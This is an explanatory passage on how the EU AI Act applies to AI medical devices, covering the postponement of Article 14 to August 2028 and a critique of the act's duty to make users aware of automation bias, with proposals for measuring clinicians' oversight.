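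Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess the product. This includes most medical devices with AI, but may exclude some low-risk ones that manufacturers can certify themselves.

Article 14 does not yet apply to these devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Medical device makers had asked to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The amendments did not allow this, but under the political agreement behind them the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate device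 law. A separate proposal to revise device law would reduce the AI Act's role further, so these duties could change again before 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the act names. The act requires developers to enable users' awareness of it. They argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on developers alone, because automation bias also depends on conditions that hospitals control, such as workload. Hospitals have a separate duty to assign oversight to competent people. The awareness duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on software often requires knowing what the right decision was.

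Awareness is also a weak remedy. Wrong advice still influenced the physicians in Pakistan after their course on AI, and warning people about anchoring hasn't worked either. The broader requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is more promising, because a regulator could test it. Developers could report how many of the software's errors clinicians correct and how many of its right answers they override. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. But by October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one standard for the act, on quality management.
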